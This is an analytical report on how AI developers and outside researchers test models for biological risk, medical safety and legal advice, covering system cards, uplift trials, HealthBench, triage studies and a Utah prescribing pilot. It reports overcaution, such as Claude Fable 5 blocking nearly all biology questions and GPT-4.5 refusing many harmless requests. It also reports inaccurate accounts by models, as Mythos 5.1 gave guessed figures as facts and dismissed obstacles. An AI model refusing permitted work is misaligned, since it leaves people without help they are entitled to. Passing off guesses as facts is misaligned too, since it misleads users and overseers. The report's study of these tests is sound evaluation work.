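The contents page of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists ten sets of results on biological risk. They include a controlled trial, red teaming by experts, and red teaming with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. Chemical risks have one section, and radiological and nuclear risks share another. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, lists two controlled trials in biology. Turner (2026) reports in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that OpenAI's card for the model covers biology on pages 7 to 22.

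Public benchmarks omit nearly all of this testing. Prandi and colleagues found only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats among 194,955. Biosecurity specialists keep many of their test questions private, so biology looks neglected in public collections even though companies test for biological risks at their major releases.

### Where the expertise came from

Much of the outside expertise came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that writes test questions and evaluates models before release. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that the organisation's AI team tripled in 2025 and now combines expertise in virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy.

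Outside experts can prompt quick changes to a model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave the organisation access on October 26, about three weeks before the public release. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests in one hazardous set, although previous models had refused them all. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings four days after getting access, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault might never have reached the public. But attackers sometimes get past filters, and OpenAI can switch them off for approved users, so the model's own refusals still matter.

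Developers have also used several smaller sources of expertise. Anthropic built two of its longer tests with the consultancy Deloitte, SecureBio and Signature Science, a US government contractor. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics to see whether a model could predict which hypotheses an experiment would support. It also worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, on *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*.

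Sometimes a developer pays outsiders to check its methods rather than to run their own tests. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained them to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them in areas such as biology and hacking. Few outside groups had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review its plans and results over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response and explained why it rejected some suggestions.

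Researchers at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory also ran a small pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), with staff who had no laboratory experience. Some could use an OpenAI model and the internet, and the others could use only the internet.

None of these arrangements is specific to biology. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that an auditor without the necessary expertise subcontract the work or join a consortium, and either approach would work just as well for law or social care.

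### From exam questions to controlled trials

Written questions are the easiest tests to repeat for each new model. One widely used set, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks which statements in a list are true and counts an answer as correct only if every choice is right. Someone guessing at a list of six statements would succeed less than 2% of the time. Experts average about 22%, and SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the questions it didn't refuse.

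Expert probing is more open-ended. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to work through scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. With so few raters, one person's way of working with the model can change the result considerably.

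A controlled trial measures what people actually manage to do. Researchers divide people into a group with AI models and a group without, then compare their success:

uplift = success rate with a model ÷ success rate without one

An uplift of 1 means that the model made no difference. Two trials published in February 2026 measured uplift for novices and got very different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported on practical work in a laboratory run by the research group Active Site. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used written and programming problems that people could do at a computer.

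| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based trial |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 57 |
| Comparison | 77 with models and the internet, 76 with the internet only | Models and the internet, or the internet only |
| Time allowed | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Main result | 5.2% with models finished the core tasks, against 6.6% without | People with models were 4.16 times as accurate |
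| 95% interval for uplift | 0.24 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

The laboratory percentages are based on only four people who succeeded with models and five who succeeded without. Hong and colleagues had expected far more, planning for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. With so few successes, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help.

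Partial progress gives a better idea of the models' effect. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated a 1.42-fold uplift, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Still, models from mid-2025 most likely helped novices modestly in the laboratory, and a fivefold effect looks very unlikely.

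Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect, and their novices beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices had ample time. The models alone also often outscored the novices using them. Some of the uplift may therefore come from novices passing on the models' answers, which helps much less in laboratory work than on a written test.

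### Why testing grew in biology

The simplest explanation for this testing is that an engineered outbreak could kill huge numbers of people and nobody could reverse it, which gives a company a reason to test even if an attack is unlikely. Safety frameworks also make the testing a recurring task, because somebody has to judge each powerful new model against the thresholds a company has written down. Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and whether it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones.

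Government interest and the law have reinforced this. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. But OpenAI was recruiting specialists in biological risk in 2022, well before that law, so legal pressure can't be the original cause.

Ease of grading explains the use of written questions but not the laboratory trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and occupied a team of four for more than a year, according to METR (2026), where one of the trial's two senior authors works. Participants spent roughly 22,600 hours in the laboratory. The funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

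Commercial demand doesn't explain the testing well either. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions, including those from legitimate researchers, and loosened the block only later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that beneficial and harmful uses are often difficult to tell apart. A company that cared only about sales probably wouldn't have turned away so many customers. But developers also want to sell models to scientists, and some tests, such as OpenAI's on predicting experiments, measure commercially useful skills as well as dangerous ones.

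A small community of specialists ready to do the work also helped. SecureBio staff helped write the Virology Capabilities Test, worked on the computer-based trial and reanalysed the laboratory trial. Stephen Turner, who reviewed OpenAI's tests, spent years at Signature Science. This overlap makes new tests quick to organise, but it means the people who judge a test have often worked with those who wrote it.

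Familiarity with the risk may still have helped put biology on the list. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, studied biophysics before working on AI, and AI safety researchers knew biosecurity specialists and shared their interest in catastrophes. But the biology evaluations show that a company can test a field thoroughly even if its own engineers don't understand it, because developers found outside experts once they had decided that the risk mattered.

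### Whether the tests measure real danger

Specialists disagree on how much any of these results show about the chance of an attack. Turner, who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, reviewed the tests in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). The review is mostly about the gap between what the tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk. Part of that gap exists because an attack would take many steps and a test covers only a few. Even the laboratory trial gave people a fully equipped laboratory and separate tasks, so success there wouldn't show that someone could set up a laboratory and complete a whole project.

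The trial could also have understated the danger. Participants had four hours of training in using AI models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. METR counted four frontier models launched during the trial, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. A determined attacker could practise for longer and use a better model.

The main dispute is why the models helped so little. One view is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing something rather than reading about it. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this view. If this view is right, better models will still have trouble helping novices.

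Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, argue that bad advice was also to blame. They examined a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who attempted it with help from models as having chosen correctly, but some had requested several options, only a few of which were right. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 ended up using a plan that could work. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, so hands-on skill may have been less of an obstacle than the overall results suggest.

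The 41% is probably too optimistic as a forecast, because people who got the plan right may also have been better at practical work. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. That is a good reason not to judge current models by the 2025 result, and a new trial would be much more informative than further argument about the old one.

Even an accurate figure for uplift wouldn't establish the risk of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would be associated with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates moved closer together after they saw the completed trial's results and one another's forecasts. Such agreement is useful to policymakers, but the forecasters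 could all be wrong in the same direction.

Novices may not be the most important people to study. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five cases from 2026 in which researchers used Claude for worrying biological research. METR warns that trials with expert teams will be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define.

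Developers accept many of these criticisms. Anthropic plans to drop one of its automated biology tests because it doubts that a good score means a design would work in reality. It mainly replies that it doesn't need to prove a danger before acting on it. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 explains that the company released the model with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help significantly with weapons. It has treated later models the same way, but acknowledges that it can't say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the lower threshold.

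This is a reasonable answer when a mistake could be catastrophic and the safeguards are affordable. It is less satisfactory for the higher threshold, which concerns replacing scarce experts, because Anthropic still has to decide whether a model has crossed it. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. METR suggests running in-depth trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run at each release.

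### When the answer is wrong

A model's mistakes are reassuring in a test for misuse. About half of the 60 people in the reanalysis ended up with a plan that couldn't work, which lowers the estimate of how much the models would help an attacker. But the same bad advice would harm a student or junior researcher with an honest purpose. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise an incorrect answer or ask the right follow-up question.

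Anthropic's experts noticed something similar. Mythos 5.1 presented optimistic plans, dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to question the model caught more of its errors, while others repeated them in their later work. Anthropic mostly tested a version without the usual safeguards, which may have made the problem worse. Even so, a patient asking about an infection is much less likely than a virologist to notice a made-up figure.

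Companies test medical answers separately, and their biological risk tests can't replace those tests. SecureBio's refusal test includes harmless questions to make sure a model doesn't refuse everything about biology. But it measures only whether the model answers them, so a confident wrong answer would still pass.

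## Medicine

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages in early 2026 were about health. That is a larger share than Chatterji and colleagues found for programming a year earlier. OpenAI has worked with hundreds of doctors on its medical tests, so medicine hasn't suffered the neglect that the familiarity claim predicts. It is less clear that the tests resemble what happens when a worried person or a busy doctor asks a chatbot for advice.

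### The limits of exam questions

Early medical tests mostly used multiple-choice questions, often from doctors' exams. Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 answered 86.5% of MedQA questions correctly, according to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026). Ethan Goh, who leads a medical AI research group at Stanford, pointed out in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* that models were already scoring close to 100% on such tests when OpenAI published its own medical benchmark in 2025.

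A high exam score is weak evidence of safety because exam questions include the relevant symptoms, leave out most of the irrelevant ones and list the possible answers. Patients find it difficult to do most of this themselves. A man with chest pain may tell a chatbot about last night's curry and forget to mention that his father died of a heart attack at 50. "Medicine is messy, is incomplete; it's stochastic," Adam Mahdi of the University of Oxford said in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

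Exams also give every mistake the same weight, so a model loses one mark whether it forgets the name of an enzyme or chooses a drug that would kill the patient. *No-Harm-Jury* cites an evaluation in which physicians judged between 5% and 13% of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions unsafe, and another that found that the standard benchmarks underrepresent patients' questions.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

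OpenAI published HealthBench in May 2025 to test models on more than exam questions. It worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries and together covered 26 specialties and 49 languages. The test contains 5,000 conversations with members of the public or health workers, grouped into seven themes such as emergencies and handling uncertainty. OpenAI generated some of the conversations artificially, took the rest from people trying to make models fail, and selected conversations for difficulty.

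The model being tested reads a conversation and writes one reply. Physicians have already written a rubric for that conversation, in which each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. There are 48,562 criteria in all, or about ten per conversation. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score follows:

score = points from all the criteria met ÷ total positive points available

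Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, misses a dose and asks what to do. The penalty in this example is a real HealthBench criterion quoted in *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026). The other three criteria are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to contact the clinic that manages their warfarin | +6 | Met | Met |
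| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Asks when the missed dose was due | +4 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends a double dose after a missed one | −8 | Met | Not met |
| Total out of 15 | | 7 (47%) | 6 (40%) |

Answer A could cause serious bleeding, yet it scores higher than a safe answer with little detail. A HealthBench average therefore measures overall quality, and assessing safety requires looking at the penalties separately.

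Agnoli and colleagues tested AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. In September 2026 they typed 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google and graded the summaries with OpenAI's method. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. Where the rubric listed a specific false or potentially harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries made it. The low overall score is probably due in part to brevity, since the summaries averaged 283 words and did worst on completeness, but brevity does not excuse harmful claims.

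### Checking the grader against doctors

OpenAI needed an automatic grader because doctors couldn't read tens of thousands of criteria again for every new model. To check GPT-4.1 as the grader, it collected 60,896 judgements from 186 of its doctors on 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a reply and one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the grader's agreement with the doctors had a macro F1 of 0.709, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". The doctors marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right that often but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

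GPT-4.1 is clearly better than that, and does about as well as a doctor. In a sample of 3,000 cases, Agnoli and colleagues measured 0.707 for GPT-4.1 against the doctors and 0.681 for the doctors against one another. Matching the doctors is a low standard, however, because they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They disagreed more often on whether a reply had asked for enough context (30.0%) or handled an emergency referral properly (25.8%), which are two of the behaviours that matter most to a patient at home.

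Some of this disagreement might be avoidable. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing or ambiguous information in a conversation more than doubled the odds that doctors disagreed, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. Most of the disagreement was specific to individual cases, and neither the doctors' specialties nor the wording of the criteria explained much of it.

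The check also covered only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, not the tens of thousands that physicians wrote for individual conversations, such as the warfarin penalty. *MeditronFO* (2026) shows that two graders can pass the same check and still give the same model different scores. It used Google's Gemma-4-31B, which also matched the doctors about as well as they matched one another, but was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the 34 general criteria and more lenient on the specific ones.

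*GAPS* (2025) criticises the rubrics themselves because physicians chose the points by judgement, without saying why one item deserved more than another and without a formal link to medical guidelines. The paper proposes its own benchmark, built automatically from guidelines, so its criticism isn't neutral. Guidelines would make the points easier to justify, but they rarely cover things like whether a frightened parent will understand the answer.

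Despite these faults, the work is serious. OpenAI paid for the expert labour that made it possible to grade free-form medical answers automatically. How easy a field is to grade therefore depends partly on what a company chooses to spend money on, which makes difficulty of grading a weaker explanation for leaving other professions out.

### Newer models and newer tests

Scores on HealthBench rose quickly. OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o and 67.2% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. On the hardest conversations, the same two models scored 0.0% and 46.2%.

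OpenAI then built HealthBench Professional for doctors' own work in consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples come from doctors trying to expose weaknesses in the models, and that OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in the ChatGPT for Clinicians product and 48.1 without the product's extra tools, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 47.0. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, and answers written by doctors scored 43.7.

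The doctors had unlimited time and access to the internet, so the comparison seems to favour them. But they may have written as doctors do to colleagues, briefly and without the obvious steps, each of which loses points under a rubric when left out. OpenAI also wrote the test, ran it on its rivals' models and makes the product that scored highest. It has published the questions, so others can check.

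Before launching ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI had doctors try it in their everyday work. The doctors rated 99.6% of the responses in 6,924 conversations safe and accurate. If each conversation is counted once, about 28 fell short. This test is closer to real use than any fixed set of questions, but it depends on the doctors noticing mistakes.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reported on GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users get. A panel of physicians compared its answers with those of older models and of other physicians, who again had unlimited time but no AI. The panel reviewed 3,500 responses and rated the new model's highest. The model missed fewer warning signs than the other physicians and less often failed to ask for information it needed.

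By November OpenAI was testing agents that click through patient records. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, describes one task in which the model read notes on a child's fracture and records of the child's weight, then drafted ibuprofen instructions for a clinician to approve. Reviewers rated GPT-6 Astra's actions clinically safe in 99% of 325 tasks. About three tasks were therefore unsafe, and with so few, the true rate of unsafe tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.7%. That range matters if a hospital runs thousands of these tasks a week.

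Other groups have begun testing in clinics. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, from March 2026, tested a diagnostic chatbot in a primary care clinic. A feasibility study mainly shows that such testing is practical, and detecting rare harm would require a much larger trial.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

The best-known independent study gave chatbots to ordinary people. Bean, Rocher and colleagues announced the results in February 2026 in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* gives the sample as 1,298 people in the UK, most of whom had no medical training.

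Doctors wrote ten scenarios for the trial. The University of Oxford (2026) describes two of them: a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out with friends, and a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor.

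Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) reports that the chatbots didn't help people make better decisions than other methods did. DistilINFO (2026), a health news site, adds that participants chose the right course of action less than half the time. In their press release, the researchers make the stronger claim that chatbots are "less helpful than search engines". Reuters' version is safer, because people in the comparison group could use any source they preferred, not just search engines.

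In AFP's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026), study co-author Rebecca Payne concluded that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". That conclusion is too broad to draw from the three models tested. One of them, GPT-4o, scored 32.0% on HealthBench, less than half of GPT-5's score in 2025, so OpenAI was already selling far better models when the paper came out. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it with more care or with less.

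A better model wouldn't necessarily fix the problems the Oxford trial measured, because a person still has to decide what to tell the chatbot, understand the reply and act on it. HealthBench grades a single reply to a conversation written in advance, so a model earns points for asking a good question even if most people would ignore it. OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 Instant asks for context more often is encouraging. Repeating the Oxford trial with that model would show whether people answer its questions.

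### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can use people's own medical records, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York published a test of it on 23 February. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the test the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* summarises a test of ChatGPT Health on triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases across 21 areas of medicine, and three physicians independently sorted them into four levels, from non-urgent to emergency. ChatGPT Health did well on the two middle levels, but its advice wasn't urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and was too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases.

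The researchers ran each case under 16 conditions, such as a patient playing down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of less urgent advice by 11.7. If 10% of answers would otherwise have shifted towards less urgent care, an increase of that size would raise the share to about 57%. Race and gender had no significant effect.

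ChatGPT Health recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions. It did worse with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and with approaching respiratory failure, sometimes recommending an appointment within 24 to 48 hours. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a case in which the model's explanation correctly identified early respiratory failure but the model still advised the patient to wait, an error that an exam asking only for the diagnosis would have missed.

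The 52% failure rate is less precise than it looks. The 960 responses came from only 60 cases, so a few difficult emergencies could account for much of it. The cases were tidy descriptions written by clinicians, which may not represent the messages patients send. But if a model recommends waiting even when it gets the relevant facts in one neat paragraph, better communication won't solve the problem.

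In May, OpenAI changed the model that free users get. In June, it reported that the new model missed fewer warning signs, without mentioning the Mount Sinai study. The 52% describes the product of early 2026, so it shouldn't be quoted as the current rate. OpenAI's June results don't show how often the new model sends emergency patients home, so they can't replace that figure. Running the same 60 cases on the new model would take very little time.

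### NOHARM and the errors doctors might miss

Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested advice to doctors. They drew 100 cases in ten specialties from real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a family doctor writes to a specialist about a patient, and changed enough details to protect the patients' identities. They then made ten variants of each case by altering details that shouldn't change the advice.

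For each case, the evaluation lists actions a doctor might plausibly take, with 4,249 actions across all cases. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Failing to recommend an action rated 9 is a severe error of omission, and recommending one rated 1 is a severe error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed. A model matched each answer to the list, and its matches were slightly closer to the physicians' matches than those were to each other.

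In one case a patient with advanced melanoma had suffered a dangerous reaction to a cancer drug and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring the patient to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead at a slower rate with protective medication.

The study's main analysis covered 20 general-purpose models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard for a doctor to catch because an answer that leaves out one vital test still looks complete.

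News reports tend to quote "up to 24.6%", the figure for the worst system tested. The grader was also strict, so an answer that implied a follow-up appointment without stating it could count as an omission. When the researchers scored a doctor who did nothing, the potential for severe harm was 37%, higher than for any model. Even a mediocre model might therefore be an improvement for a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist.

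The researchers also ran a randomised trial with 101 American doctors, using GPT-5.4. Each doctor handled six cases: two without AI, two with the model available and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the doctors' plans, but they still did worse than many AI systems working alone. When they used the chat, they sent an average of 1.8 messages and often left out good suggestions the model had given them. If they had included all of these suggestions, their plans would have been better than both the ones they wrote and the model's own.

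This makes it harder to dismiss the Oxford result as a problem with old models and untrained users. The doctors had a strong model from 2026 and years of experience, and much of the model's advice still went unused. A clinician's mistakes can also influence the model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that some of the 21 models tested repeated harmful next steps when the clinician's reasoning they were given included them. Asking each model several times and keeping only the steps that appeared in most answers reduced the problem. For 10 of the 21, it would have removed every repeated step that could lead to death.

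NOHARM includes models as recent as GPT-5.5, so it is not yet far out of date. Several of its authors have worked as paid consultants for Google or Google DeepMind, although its results for Gemini 2.5 Pro are not favourable.

### When the tests came out

OpenAI usually had some medical evidence by the time it released a health product, and often published the two together:

| Product | Available | OpenAI's published test |
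|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | January 2026, more widely in the US from July | HealthBench, May 2025 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | First half of 2026 | HealthBench Professional, with the launch |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | Comparison with physicians' answers, June 2026 |
| Agents for patient records | November 2026 | 325 reviewed tasks, with the launch |

Commercial demand accounts for the table better than the other explanations do. The tests moved from conversations with the public to doctors' paperwork as OpenAI began offering products to doctors. Legal pressure came too late to explain why the tests began. In July 2026, more than a year after HealthBench appeared, CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reported on a case that accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence.

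Independent tests came later, though sometimes only slightly. Mount Sinai's researchers finished theirs 47 days after ChatGPT Health launched. OpenAI then had five months before it opened the service more widely, as *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced. The Oxford trial took much longer, and the models it tested were out of date by the time it was published. Recruitment and peer review take time, so an outside group will struggle to finish a trial before a company replaces the model, but the company could run the same trial before release.

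### Utah's staged review

A regulator can require testing with real patients. Around the start of 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions. The 12-month pilot covers nearly 200 common medications, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. The system can renew only what a licensed professional has already prescribed.

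Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician must check the system's first 250 renewals in each class of drug before it can approve any in that class on its own. After that, physicians review a random sample of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reports that Utah suspended some of its rules on professional licensing, conduct and remote prescribing to allow this. The state wants the data for legislators who may later have to write permanent rules.

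If physicians find no unsafe renewals among the 250 in the first stage, the true rate is probably below about 1.2%. An error that happens once in 1,000 renewals has only a 22% chance of appearing among them. Such errors will eventually appear in the 10% sample if the system handles enough prescriptions, but nine out of ten patients affected by one will already have their pills. A physician who reviews the decision may also not know how the patient fares afterwards.

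Fortune (2026) reports that state officials expect the pilot to lower costs, reduce lapses in medication and save doctors work, especially in rural areas, and that physician groups have warned about the risks to patients. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the pilot "a flawed regulatory playbook". Renewing prescriptions is among the easier things a doctor does, so success in the pilot would be poor evidence for letting an AI system start new treatment.

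Even so, the pilot imposes a safeguard that chatbot companies seldom adopt. The state decides in advance how many real decisions physicians must check before the system gets more freedom. Doctronic had to accept these terms because prescribing requires a licence. A chatbot needs no licence to tell someone to wait two days before seeing a doctor, although that advice could be more dangerous than a repeat prescription for a cholesterol drug.

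### What was missing

OpenAI had ample medical expertise to draw on. By June 2026, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 model responses for the company, and few companies of any kind could claim as much expert review. As in biology, OpenAI went outside the company for knowledge that most of its engineers presumably lacked. In medicine, though, most of the harm comes from people relying on the models' answers.

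The largest gap was in tests of what people do with an answer. Doctors took part in nearly every stage of OpenAI's work, writing the criteria, grading the replies and trying to make the models fail, but the patient was usually represented by fixed text. Engineers and doctors might both overlook this gap because they are used to judging whether an answer is correct. The Oxford researchers ran such a test with about 1,300 people recruited online. OpenAI could easily do the same, since its chatbot answers health questions from more than 230 million people a week.

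Access to patients' data is a different kind of obstacle. Wu and colleagues could build NOHARM from real consultations because they worked inside a hospital system, and they point out that privacy rules make this difficult for AI companies. This may partly explain why companies have published few papers on medicine. It also gives companies a good reason to work with hospitals, and gives hospitals some power to insist that the results be published.

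OpenAI released HealthBench for anyone to use, and researchers have used it to test Google's summaries. The company has been less open about what happens in real conversations. In June it reported that the share of health responses with a possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months, but it didn't give the share itself. A drop of about 71% could be from 7% to 2%, which would leave 20 million responses with a possible error in every billion, or from 0.7% to 0.2%, which would leave 2 million.

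## Law

Health has its own chapter in OpenAI's system cards. Law has appeared mainly in a test of whether models decline to give legal advice, which later cards no longer mention, and in a test for factual errors on several topics. Academics and lawyers have written many other tests of legal skill, but few of them show whether someone without a lawyer would be worse off for trusting a chatbot.

### Declining to give legal advice

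Many places allow only licensed lawyers to advise people on their own cases, so AI companies call legal advice "regulated". In its system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) listed "regulated advice (e.g., medical or legal advice)" among the harmful content that a model shouldn't provide on request, along with hateful content and help with wrongdoing. An automatic grader checked the responses against OpenAI's policies. GPT-4.5 and the two older models it was compared with all got perfect scores for regulated advice. OpenAI also had a harder set of requests for seven of its 13 categories, but not for regulated advice.

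The category then seems to have disappeared. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from August, describes the same kind of test but gives only hateful content and illicit advice as examples. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2 in December, reports results for 11 categories of disallowed content, including mental health and emotional reliance but not legal or medical advice.

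There are at least two innocent explanations. OpenAI was retiring its older tests because recent models passed nearly all of them. It had also trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety policies allowed, rather than refuse certain requests outright as earlier models were taught to do, and a test that rewards refusing legal questions no longer fits well with that approach.

OpenAI kept a rule about legal advice after that first test. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi lists "Provide information without giving regulated advice" among the company's rules for its models. When OpenAI reworded its usage policies in October 2025, some lawyers celebrated what they took to be a ban on legal advice. The Decoder found that earlier versions already had a similar warning and that the models' behaviour hadn't changed. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability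 Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), ChatGPT would still draft a contract on request, and the policy was part of an effort to protect OpenAI from liability.

A rule like this can protect a company without protecting the user. Suppose a tenant has seven days to respond to an eviction notice and asks a chatbot how long they have. These are three possible answers and how they would probably do on two kinds of test:

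| Answer | Test for regulated advice | Test of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to answer and suggests a lawyer | Pass | Fail |
| Says 14 days, and adds that this is general information | Probably pass | Fail |
| Says seven days and tells the tenant exactly what to file | Possibly fail | Pass |

The second answer is the most dangerous, because the tenant could miss the deadline while believing there was a week to spare. The first is safer but can still do harm, because a tenant who can't afford a lawyer still doesn't know the deadline. OpenAI separately tested whether GPT-4.5 refused harmless requests, and the model complied with only 71% of those in the standard set. That figure covers all subjects, so it doesn't show how often the model refused ordinary legal questions.

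### Checking legal facts

OpenAI has tested legal accuracy as part of its work on hallucinations, false statements models make up. For GPT-5.2, it used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a model pick out those on five topics, one of which was law and regulation. A second model with web access looked for factual errors in the answers. When GPT-5.2 Thinking could browse the web, its hallucination rate was below 1% on all five topics.

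This is better evidence about legal advice than the test for regulated advice, because the questions resemble what people really ask and the grader checks whether the answers are true. But a rate below 1% can still leave many answers with a mistake. OpenAI's GPT-5 card defines the hallucination rate as the share of factual claims that contain an error, and one answer can make many claims. If 1% of claims are wrong and an answer makes 20 of them, then

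chance of at least one error = 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

The true figure is probably lower, because 1% is the upper limit and errors tend to cluster in the same answers. Still, someone who reads "below 1%" as the share of bad answers could be off by a factor of ten or more.

The method also misses some of the errors that matter most in law. It checks only the claims an answer makes, so it wouldn't catch a failure to mention a deadline. In Wu and colleagues' medical test, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and legal advice could easily have the same problem. A statement can also be true in Ohio and false in Texas, so a grader that isn't told where the user lives may be unable to judge it.

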